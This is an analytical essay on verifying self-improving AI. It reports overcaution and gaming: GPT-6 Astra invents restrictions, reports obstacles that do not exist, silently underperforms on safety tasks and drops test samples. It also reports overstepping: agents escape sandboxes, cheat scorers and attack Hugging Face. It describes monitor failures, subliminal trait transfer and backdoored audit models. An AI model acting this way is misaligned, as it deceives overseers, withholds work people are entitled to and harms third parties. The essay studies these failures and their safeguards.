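One remedy is to test the checker on cases with known answers. *RoboDx* (2026) did this for a verifier that judges repairs to robot software. The verifier accepted correct repairs in all 592 checks and rejected all 1,480 wrong ones. The wrong repairs came from applying only five recipes, such as deleting tests or changing a number at random, to 296 tasks. The rule of three would put the rate of wrong acceptances below about 0.2%, but that bound may not hold for other kinds of wrong repair. In the main experiment, the verifier accepted two wrong repairs that left the robot spinning on the spot after it reached its goal. The instructions required the robot to stop there, but the verifier measured only forward speed.

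A system that checks its own answers may also accept a wrong answer because of the same mistaken belief that produced it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models that answered questions about medical images, then verified and revised their answers over five rounds. When the first answer was wrong, the verifier accepted a wrong answer at some point in 87.67% of cases. A redesigned check reduced this rate to 42.72%.

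Systems can also improve their verifiers, but they need a way to judge the changes. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that a revised verifier isn't better just because it accepts more updates, and that its own standards can't establish whether it is better. *Veritas* (2026) uses a benchmark's official verdicts as an outside standard. In each round, a model or the researchers propose an edit to a program that builds verifiers. The system keeps the edit only if the resulting verifiers agree more closely with the official verdicts on tasks set aside for validation. It kept an edit in only four of 32 rounds.

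Such outside verdicts exist for programming benchmarks, but there is no official list of which future models are safe. Luo and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of examples with known outcomes, covering old and new kinds of failure, and a separate evaluation that the system cannot influence. A checker updated only on examples it chose may keep missing the same failures, and one updated only on recent failures may get worse at recognising older ones. A fixed set can reveal either problem, but only for failures that someone has already seen.

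### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If one generation produces training data for the next, inspecting the data for anything dangerous may not be enough. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it produce sequences containing only numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. The researchers called this "subliminal learning".

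A harmful trait passed on in the same way. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then had this model generate numbers and removed any with obvious bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time. The original model never gave such answers, and students trained on numbers from harmless teachers gave them less than 1% of the time.

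The effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. It did appear between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which share their initial parameters. A small calculation explains why a common starting point matters. Let the student start with the parameters that the teacher had before its own training changed them by a small amount d. The teacher's outputs on some input then differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how strongly each parameter affects each output. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is:

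dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any input moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it. If a small training step gave the teacher its preference for owls, a small step of imitation on numbers will tend to give the student some of that preference too. If the two models have different starting points, their J matrices differ and the argument no longer holds. The argument also covers only very small steps and gives no estimate of the effect's strength, so the experiments were necessary.

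Filtering the content of the data cannot reliably stop this. Cloud and colleagues also asked AI models to find the hidden trait in the data, and the models failed, so an AI inspector would not necessarily do better than a human one. Developers are better protected if they know which model produced the data and what was wrong with that model. These experiments suggest that training the successor from a different base model also helps. A system that improves itself by further training its current version lacks that protection, because the teacher and student share their starting point.

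### An AI safety researcher that withholds effort

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra does less work than it could on some safety research tasks without telling the user. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, employees first noticed this on 20 August. Astra added unnecessary preconditions, dropped solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project on evaluating sabotage by models made no progress for days, then progressed quickly after the researcher switched to another model.

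OpenAI tested this with pairs of programming tasks. The code in each pair was technically identical, but variable names, comments and documentation presented it as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored essentially the same on both.

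To investigate the cause, OpenAI removed certain attempts from the comparison and measured the gap again:

| Attempts left out | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Explicit refusals | 5 points |
| Also those whose written reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Ethical doubt therefore accompanied most of the gap, although this doesn't prove that the doubt caused it. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. IT之家 reports that OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no sign that Astra was hiding its abilities, trying to influence its deployment or strategically obstructing safety research. OpenAI could not rule out motives that the model left out of its reasoning. That reservation deserves some weight because, in a test described by the publication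 Transformer, Astra was the only model that could answer a question while writing out reasoning about something else.

Training may have encouraged the behaviour. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, and one automated grader scored covertly reduced help higher than either an open refusal or complete work. If that grader contributed, one AI system taught another to withhold effort by scoring its work wrongly, but OpenAI has not established this. OpenAI also found that one training dataset made the model more likely to invent restrictions. Subtracting the dataset's effect from the finished model closed the gap, but OpenAI could not show that the dataset alone explained the behaviour.

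*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, collects reactions that differ over how alarming this is. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the model was uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break their safeguards. Researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would simply say it did not want to help. Nate Soares of MIRI considered the model's behavior a surprise that should make developers hold back from recursive self-improvement.

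The damage to the evidence does not depend on the motive. In some cases, Astra removed test samples from safety evaluations without clearly explaining why. If an agent silently dropped 400 of 1,000 samples and the rest passed, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate, not the 0.3% the researcher believed. If the dropped samples were the ones that looked most dangerous, the remaining 600 would put no bound on failures of that kind.

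In ordinary internal use, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. These rates are low, but they count only cases where the model wrote the decision down. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the sessions that had made researchers suspicious. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both of the newer GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

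### Why automated alignment research is hard to check

Even an AI system that does its best at safety research could produce misleading evidence of safety. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps people show that the next generation is not scheming. They assume that the first agent is not scheming and that no agent sabotages the work. The plan can still fail if the research contains errors that nobody notices, because people would then confidently deploy a dangerous successor.

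Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, distinguish crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success, such as whether a proof is valid, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. For some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. Much capabilities research is fairly crisp, since a developer can train a model and measure its score. Alignment researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models with deliberate flaws, and judge how much the results reveal about the powerful model.

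People make mistakes in such judgements too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they overlook, much as repairs did in the tool-storage task.
- AI systems may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model under examination.
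- Agents can write more papers than people can review carefully, and some of their arguments may be beyond human understanding.
- Agents with the same weights and training are likely to make the same mistakes.

In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier errors. Physicists, for example, gave up the aether, the medium through which light supposedly travelled, after experiments and a better theory. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct an error if they discover it only by deploying a dangerous model.

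Errors can also arise when researchers combine results that are individually correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but that all rely on the same assumption about how AI systems work. As an illustration, suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming. Each paper always gives a reassuring result if the agent is not scheming, and does so half the time if it is. If all ten results are reassuring and independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers are reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. The chance of scheming after ten reassuring results is then about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times higher.

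Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways of training agents to do this work reliably. Developers could train them on related tasks that are easier to judge, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But developers cannot measure whether it does unless they can judge the harder task. The other way is scalable oversight, which helps people judge work too difficult for them to assess directly. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person has to decide only one crucial point. This works best when a claim breaks into separate steps. Existing versions lack a method for combining many uncertain results that depend on each other.

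The argument shows how the plan could fail but includes no estimate of how likely this is. Its examples from current models are errors that people found, such as GPT-5.5 falsely claiming to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. These show that models produce misleading work, but not how much of it reviewers miss. To measure that, Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team of agents hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. They also suggest giving agents the records of completed research projects the agents have not seen, and comparing their conclusions with the known results.

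Conitzer objects to full automation on more basic grounds. He calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms", because building the AI that does the research would be the last alignment work people did. Once people stop contributing, the initial system is either aligned with them or not, and everything afterwards follows from that. He allows a possible exception if the AI could simulate people faithfully enough to get their input, but this isn't feasible today. He still thinks some automated alignment process would be better than none if developers start recursive self-improvement anyway.

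This objection applies to full automation. It is weaker if people keep tests that the system cannot change, check a sample of its conclusions and can reject the next generation. But people can do this only while they can follow the process, and Conitzer doubts that they could keep up. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the next agent will also do safety research, people must judge both whether it is scheming and whether they will be able to assess its research on the agent after it.

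### When AI checkers help

AI checkers have advantages. They can read every line of code and every record of an agent's actions, which human reviewers cannot do in 40 days. Checking can also be much easier than doing, as with mathematical proofs, and a reviewer may notice a mistake that the author has stopped seeing. *RUIBench* (2026) provides an example with coding agents that control robots. Anthropic's Claude Code claimed to have completed the task in 82.1% of the cases where it failed, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 70.9%. A fresh judge that saw only the final images the agents had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

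The same pattern appears in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers. Chen and colleagues rank checks from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's unaided assessment of itself, and find that systems improve more convincingly when they use stronger checks. They also note that many recent systems have replaced unaided self-criticism with outside signals, such as the results of running the code. Most of the papers were only months old, and AI companies publish little about their most advanced work, so the pattern may not hold there.

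Separate AI models can also check each other. In the Astra case, switching to another model revealed that the obstacles Astra reported were not real. How much a second checker adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two checkers misses a dangerous flaw with probability m, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checkers to 1 for checkers that always miss the same flaws. The probability that both miss a flaw is:

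m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 10% of flaws and their misses are independent, 1% of flaws get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the second checker catches 45% of the flaws the first missed instead of 90%. With a correlation of 1, the second checker catches none of them.

Adding more checkers doesn't solve this if they share a blind spot. Suppose each checker misses 10% of flaws, half of which no checker can detect and half of which it misses independently of the others. Adding checkers can then bring the share of flaws that they all miss closer to 5%, but not below it.

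| Number of checkers | Flaws all miss, if independent | Flaws all miss, with a 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | one in 10 billion | 5.0% |

Four independent checkers would be enough to meet a limit of one failure in 10,000 per generation, even if every successor were flawed. With the shared blind spot, no number of checkers would be enough unless fewer than about one successor in 500 had a dangerous flaw before checking. Adding checkers also blocks more good changes. If each checker independently rejects 5% of good changes and any one can block a change, ten checkers will block about 40% of the good changes.

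Developers therefore gain more from different checkers than from many copies of one. They can use models from other companies, formal tools where a property can be stated exactly, and people for a sample of the cases. Models from different companies may still share blind spots, because they learn from much of the same text and from human reviewers with similar habits. Developers can test for this by planting known flaws and counting how often all the checkers miss the same one. If they plant 300 flaws and find no joint miss, the rule of three puts the joint miss rate below about 1% for flaws of that kind, with 95% confidence. A checker that catches every planted flaw can still accept one that nobody thought to plant, as in the example of the robot left spinning at its goal.

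## Testing controls before the conditions they are meant for arise

Developers can plant flaws and stage attacks to test a control on today's systems. But some controls are meant for a future system that could defeat human oversight if it tried. Only such a system can fully test them, and if a control fails that test, the developers may have no chance to repair it. Failures on a weaker system do less harm, but a control that works there may not hold against a stronger one.

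### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this problem as that of the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system so capable that everybody dies if its aims are wrong. People can learn from their mistakes only with weaker systems. One of his examples is a system that breaks into other computers and uses them to build something smarter than itself, so the critical try could come during self-improvement, before anyone deliberately gives the system a dangerous task.

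Training has the same limitation. Developers train a model by correcting its bad outputs, but they can't correct one that kills them, so what the model learns in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects a large difference between these conditions, because a more intelligent system has more options and more ways of thinking. A problem that developers suppressed at one level of intelligence may come back at a higher one.

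Yudkowsky also expects many problems to appear late, including a system deliberately looking more aligned than it is. If that problem appears midway through the sequence, about half of the others will first arise when the system may already be deceiving its developers. Developers could try to bring the later problems on early in a laboratory. In his MIRI essay, Yudkowsky argues that this would help only if they predict the problems, reproduce them faithfully, and find solutions that still work on the real problems.

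Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment in principle, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He would accept a powerful, useful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks current methods can't meet even that very low standard, whereas Yampolskiy rejects anything short of certainty where extinction is possible.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use "Before" for the period when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals. In the period "After", the AI "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed", according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the book.

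The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, compares testing an AI to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see how he would behave as dictator of a country. The test is poor because the townspeople can still beat Bob up and take the job away. Developers could trick an AI into thinking it has a chance to take over, but then they would be testing a system that is easy to fool. They could also try to reproduce the internal state that a real opportunity would cause, but that requires a theory of how the AI thinks, which nobody could have tested when the AI had a real opportunity. Successors make this harder, since their internals may differ from those researchers studied.

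### The reply from continuity

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that people can learn about alignment before the first critical try, though he accepts that they have to get it right on that try. Researchers can already experiment with small models of alignment failures and try to understand how networks work. He expects AI systems to gradually become better at improving themselves, by doing research much as people do. Developers would keep training them as their intelligence grows, so safety training would never have to carry over from a weak system to a far stronger one in a single step.

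Christiano also answers the argument about problems that appear late. He argues that researchers can study deception in advance, because models capable of some deception will exist before models capable of taking over. Solving deception would let researchers observe the remaining problems. If they fail to solve it, the outcome is bad anyway, so the problems that deception hides add little to the overall risk.

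OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak makes a similar case in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He replaces the single Bob with many generations of Bobs. Early Bobs work as interns, later ones manage teams, and eventually a Bob may run a town and then a province. A takeover would come as a surprise only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds highly unlikely. He expects increasingly severe failures along the way, each of which people can learn from.

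Barak reads METR's measurements as showing that the length of tasks AI can complete quadruples every year. At that rate, a successor that arrives after 40 days can handle tasks about 16% longer than its parent could. If the length grew sixteenfold every year, the increase would be about 35%. Either increase looks small enough for one generation to serve as a rehearsal for the next. But task length doesn't measure the ability to defeat a control, and that ability may change abruptly when a model finds its first way out of a sandbox.

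One participant in the discussion objected that continuous progress doesn't remove the gap between failures people survive and failures they don't. Another replied that the gap alone doesn't make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia even if nobody has tested it there.

### Step size, visibility and waiting

Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes two claims that people often conflate: that we must succeed the first time, and that we can't learn enough beforehand. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water has to be right the first time that it isn't poisoned, but has good reason to believe it's safe. Engineers landed people on the Moon on the first attempt after working in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real mission. The dispute over AI is therefore about whether the safer conditions are similar enough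 to those the controls are meant for.

Suppose a dangerous tendency appears k generations before a system could act on it with irreversible results. Let v be the chance that the tendency causes a failure people notice in any one generation. Let s be the chance that every system with the tendency waits, so that people notice nothing. If the generations are otherwise independent, the chance that people get no warning is:

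s + (1 − s) × (1 − v)^k

| Generations before the danger (k) | Chance of a visible failure in each (v) | Chance that the systems wait (s) | Chance of no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30% | 0% | 4% |
| 3 | 30% | 0% | 34% |
| 9 | 10% | 0% | 39% |
| 9 | 30% | 20% | 23% |

The figures are made up, but they show how the two sides can reach different conclusions from the same reasoning. Barak expects many generations, visible failures and little waiting. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable system to have good reason to wait, and the chance of no warning is at least s however many generations there are.

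Smaller steps mean more generations, and if the overall pace stays the same, each generation is in use for less time, so people have less time to notice a failure. Barak and his critics also disagree about whether steps will stay small. In the book's story, an AI turns against people during a 16-hour run on 200,000 specialised chips. Barak doubts that briefly extending a long training process would suddenly make a model misaligned. A critic replied that some training methods work well at first but go wrong when developers apply them more heavily.

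Developers may notice a failure without removing its cause. One participant in the LessWrong discussion wrote that developers already see growing failures and only patch them one at a time. Such patches may lower the chance of a visible failure later without making the system safer. Another participant pointed out that developers can catch many early failures and still miss the one that matters, and that they can't then improve the monitoring and repeat the test.

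How long a misaligned system would wait is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Barak thinks a model is unlikely to care only about taking over and yet leave the task to a descendant several generations later. One of his critics accepts that an AI might attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of success if it expected stronger AIs to replace it. A system that faces replacement in 40 days has little time to wait. However, another participant described a case in which the warnings would stop early. In this case, all misaligned systems above some level of ability can reliably hide their misalignment and are willing to let a later system take over, which becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the less able misaligned systems, which may differ from the others because they are bad at hiding.

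Christiano argues that training works against systems that bide their time by concealing their abilities, since developers constantly reward impressive results. This is a good argument against hidden abilities but a weaker one against hidden intentions, because a model can do impressive work without revealing them. Training may not always work against hidden abilities either. GPT-6 Astra's covert shortfall on safety research grew during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding its abilities.

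Carlsmith suggests avoiding one kind of critical try altogether by ensuring that no single AI is ever able to take over. This might require other AIs to restrain each one, and people would then depend on the AIs not joining forces. He considers this second kind of critical try harder to avoid. Developers who rely on AI models to check each successor are moving towards that dependence, because the checks fail if the checkers and the successor cooperate.

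### Stand-ins for the real system

Developers can't test controls on the dangerous system itself, so they use substitutes. Results from each substitute apply to the real system only if a further assumption holds.

Researchers can test controls in advance on a model they have deliberately trained to misbehave. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim, but the team that could only converse with the model did not. This result may not apply to an aim that arises by itself, because such an aim may not leave similar traces. In this study, the researchers had trained the model on documents they wrote to describe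 the flaws, and auditors with the training data could find those documents.

Researchers can also use weaker systems to estimate how well controls would work on stronger ones. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested models of different ability in games where one oversees another. It used the results to estimate the chance of success when a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The study measured ability on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should score about 91%. For a 400-point gap between the first overseer and the last system, the estimated chance of success with the best number of intermediate steps was 51.7% in debates and 10.0% when the overseer had to find a hidden weakness in code. These estimates apply to future systems only if the trends continue beyond the models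 in the study and the games resemble real oversight.

Researchers can run self-improvement at small scale, as they did with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its language model stayed fixed, so the experiment rehearsed changes to the surrounding program but not the arrival of a more capable model. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, tried a simple version of that missing step. Given one general instruction, an AI trained a small language model from scratch and then tried various improvements, apparently with some success. The new model was far less capable than the AI that built it. Small runs like these are informative about large ones only if the important failures don't depend on scale, and they are safe only if the system's isolation works.

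Staged autonomy gives a system more freedom as its record improves. *Adaptive Deployment of Untrusted LLMs Reduces Distributed Threats* (Wen et al., 2025) tests a program that adjusts its trust in a model based on the model's earlier work, then tightens or loosens supervision accordingly. Another team made the model try to slip hidden weaknesses into code. For the same amount of useful work, adjusting the supervision cut the number of hidden weaknesses by 80% compared with fixed rules. The experiment assumes that no single action is catastrophic, so the program has time to learn from minor misbehaviour. Applying the result to a more capable system also requires that its behaviour at low stakes be evidence of its behaviour at high stakes. Otherwise, the system could behave perfectly until its record had earned it enough freedom to misbehave when the stakes are high.

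Developers can combine these methods, and agreement between their results would strengthen the evidence. But all four methods are weak against a capable system that waits for a real opportunity to take over, because none of them includes one.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, a cybersecurity test at OpenAI unintentionally became a test of the company's safety controls. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, about a third of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents kept trying anyway. About 1,200 of them, each meant to work alone, began communicating. About 700 then took part in an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

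The isolation had failed both between the agents and around them. OpenAI's monitoring also missed the attack. The company's alarm went off on 19 July, 12 days after the agents first made contact, and only because agents in a separate evaluation had broken into OpenAI's own systems. A forum post, *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace during cybersecurity*, relays a report that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that had no monitoring by default. If so, the attack showed that a control can be missing where developers study dangerous behaviour, but it didn't test the monitoring.

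Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports that in the new conditions the agents still held back from manipulating people, but didn't apply the same restraint to other actions outside their tasks. A single score for how well safety training generalises would have hidden this difference.

Anthropic and AISI also found incidents similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies, which it attributed to an outside evaluator's misconfiguration. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation, or about one run in 12, compared with one case in 47,000 runs at Anthropic. The reviews covered different tasks and settings, so the figures don't show whose models were safer, but they suggest that a failure rate from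 one test environment is a poor guide to another.

Hugging Face's security team had to respond urgently, but neither the company's systems nor its customers suffered major damage. The controls don't fully explain why the harm was limited. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The agents had also chosen a target that could respond. 80,000 Hours notes that nobody knows what a similar attack would do to a bank or a hospital.

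Milder failures had come first, as Barak's argument predicts. OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, and others attacked the software service RubyGems two months before the attack on Hugging Face. But independent researchers didn't publish the evidence about the wiki until 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems attack a week later. An unnamed OpenAI employee, quoted in the same forum post, said that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. People inside the company therefore knew of at least some of the early failures, but this didn't prevent the larger one.

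Learning from a failure also takes time. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported on 22 July that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Later investigations found that the agents had a way to cheat within four hours, and attacked Hugging Face to find a way to fool the program that scored them. The only independent investigation appeared on 26 August, 50 days after the agents first made contact. At nine generations a year, a successor would have finished training by then.

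The agents' behavior didn't include everything that a control may have to face. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, from a rogue AI that has left its servers and acts to evade human control. The agents did try to hide what they had done, but mainly to get past the scorer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, draws a more worrying conclusion from the same event. He thinks agents with similar misalignment and greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage, and fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over computers across the internet. That would leave about five to nine generations to apply the lessons.

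Amodei regards today's models as excellent research subjects. He compares safety research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models could hardly act, deceive or attack anything. Tests of controls may therefore become more informative as systems get closer to being dangerous, though they also become riskier.

Publicity could spoil later rehearsals. *We need a global training cutoff of April 2026* warns that future models will learn from reports how people detected and responded to the attack, and that other agents cooperated. The argument is speculative, but the problem it describes doesn't arise in ordinary engineering tests.

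### Two nuclear precedents

Nuclear engineers have also had to assure safeguards that they couldn't test in full. If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the cooling water escapes and the fuel can overheat even after the chain reaction stops, so emergency systems pump in more water. Engineers would not break the main pipe of a working power station to test whether these systems work well enough.

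Small tests in Idaho around 1970 gave reason for concern, because steam kept much of the emergency water from reaching an electrically heated mock-up of a reactor core. But the mock-up differed from a power station in many ways, so its results, whether good or bad, didn't necessarily apply to one. The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) programme used a real reactor that produced 50 megawatts of heat, about one sixtieth as much as a large power station. Engineers deliberately caused accidents in it between 1978 and 1985.

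A smaller reactor isn't automatically a faithful model of a larger one. Engineers can reduce the power and the volume of water by the same factor, so that each litre still receives the same amount of heat. But a vessel of the same shape with one sixtieth of the volume has about four times as much wall per litre:

60^(1/3) ≈ 3.9

The small reactor exaggerates the effect of its walls, which store heat and exchange it with the water. Engineers can correct for this because they have equations for the flow of heat and water at both sizes.

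The engineers also predicted the outcome of each test beforehand, and some predictions were wrong. In the first large-break test with nuclear fuel, in December 1978, the metal around the fuel reached only about 520 °C, well below the regulatory limit of about 1,200 °C. Water had briefly wetted the fuel again early in the accident, which the computer models hadn't predicted. The engineers had to consider whether the temperature sensors fixed to the outside of the fuel rods had helped cool them. In a later test, they ran the pumps differently to prevent the early wetting, and the temperature reached about 800 °C. The tests were valuable partly because the small reactor stayed safe, but also because they corrected a theory that engineers could then apply to full-size reactors.

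The United States maintains its nuclear weapons in a similar way. It last tested one explosively in September 1992. Since then, scientists have taken weapons apart to look for ageing, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, and simulated explosions on computers. They check the simulations against data from more than 1,000 earlier explosive tests.

One of their methods compares a margin with an uncertainty. Suppose that a component must deliver at least 100 units of energy, and that scientists expect it to deliver 130, give or take 15. The margin, M, is 30 and the uncertainty, U, is 15, so:

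M/U = 30/15 = 2

A ratio above 1 means that the component should work even if the prediction is wrong by the full uncertainty, U. But scientists have to estimate U partly from old tests of similar designs, so they have good reason to keep weapons close to those designs. In 2007, the scientific advisory group JASON concluded that certification was not yet assured for a proposed new warhead that would never undergo an explosive test.

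LOFT used a small reactor to study how larger ones would behave, and the weapons programme assesses weapons decades after the last full test. Testing controls on self-improving AI would involve both problems, and the system would also keep changing its own design. Unlike water and plutonium, it could also respond to being tested.

### What would play the part of the theory

For AI, a theory would have to predict how a system's behaviour changes with its abilities and opportunities. It would also have to specify what to hold constant in a small test, as reactor engineers do with the heat per litre. Nobody knows whether the important quantity for AI is the model's size, the length of its tasks, its belief that it could succeed, or something else.

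In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls the basic problem "generalization without room for mistakes". In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he calls the missing research a "science of non-adversarial generalization", which would establish whether good motives in safe tests lead to good behaviour at the first dangerous opportunity. Detecting models that fake good motives would remain a separate problem. *Generalization and caution agenda* treats the change from supervised to unsupervised work as a distribution shift that researchers can test directly by giving models real but minor opportunities to misbehave. Extrapolating from minor opportunities to decisive ones would still rest on theory.

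Understanding how neural networks work internally might supply part of the theory. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compares current knowledge of networks to neuroscience, where researchers can explain particular mechanisms but not how the whole brain produces intelligence. In the discussion of Barak's review, one critic said they would have higher expectations of success if humans fully understood the smallest GPT-2, which is thousands of times smaller than some current models.

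Even a theory with an excellent record can fail outside the range where people have tested it. Yudkowsky and Soares' supplement gives the example of Newtonian mechanics, which explained almost everything people could measure but would fail for a spacecraft near the speed of light. At Mercury's orbital speed, Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by about one part in 80 million. At 90% of the speed of light, the true momentum is about 2.3 times what the formula gives. The only signs of the problem beforehand were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

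Developers could test a theory of AI behaviour by publishing its predictions, including which restraints will hold and which will fail, before they run each new generation. An adequate theory would have predicted, before July 2026, that OpenAI's agents would refrain from manipulating people but would still attack another company. Several correct predictions in a row would justify some confidence in the theory's predictions for the next generation, if it differs only slightly from the last. To rely on the theory for a system that has its first real chance to defeat oversight, developers would also need a reason to think it still applies.

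## Deciding when assurance is incomplete

Nobody has such a theory yet, but developers still have to decide whether to train the next model and what to let it do. Companies, legislators and campaigners have proposed delays, thresholds, limits on the process, outside inspection and bans. Each narrows a different part of the gap between the evidence people have and the evidence they need.

### Waiting periods

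On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), staff can still use the model for security and safety research during those days, once they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period for all frontier developers. It would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it.

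Testers could use the time for more trials. If they run 1,000 independent trials a day and see no failure, the rule of three gives these upper limits on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

| Waiting period | Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14,000 | about 2 in 10,000 |
| 60 days | 60,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 90 days | 90,000 | about 3 in 100,000 |

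These limits apply only in the tested conditions. If 1% of the model's later uses fall outside those conditions, extending testing from 14 to 90 days lowers the limit on the overall failure rate only from about 1.02% to about 1.003%.

People can also use the wait to investigate what a model has done. Suppose that on the first day of the wait, a new model's agents began an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and events then took as long as they did in July. The developer's alarm would go off on about the 12th day, and the first independent report would appear on about the 50th. A 14-day wait would end about five weeks before that report, whereas a 60-day wait would still be running.

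A longer wait would also change which models can help build each new one. If a new model arrives every 40 days, a 14-day wait leaves each model 26 days to work on its direct successor. With a 60-day wait, the successor would be finished before the model could contribute to capability research, so developers would have to use an older model that they had studied for longer. This assumes that every new model counts as a significant advance and that the pace of releases stays the same, although such a law would probably slow development.

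Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days (6 × 14) if six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody can stop. He considers this optimistic, because it assumes no progress during the waits and as many as six remaining generations. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. With 90-day waits, the same calculation gives 540 days, about a year and a half. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, also finds the proposed legal periods too short. Common Dreams quotes his view that they would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of full recursive self-improvement.

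Häggström's calculation covers only how long the waits postpone the danger. The waits could achieve more if testers found a serious flaw and the developer acted on it. But Anthropic's wait ends after 14 days regardless of what testers have found, while an agency could extend the wait under Amodei's proposed law.

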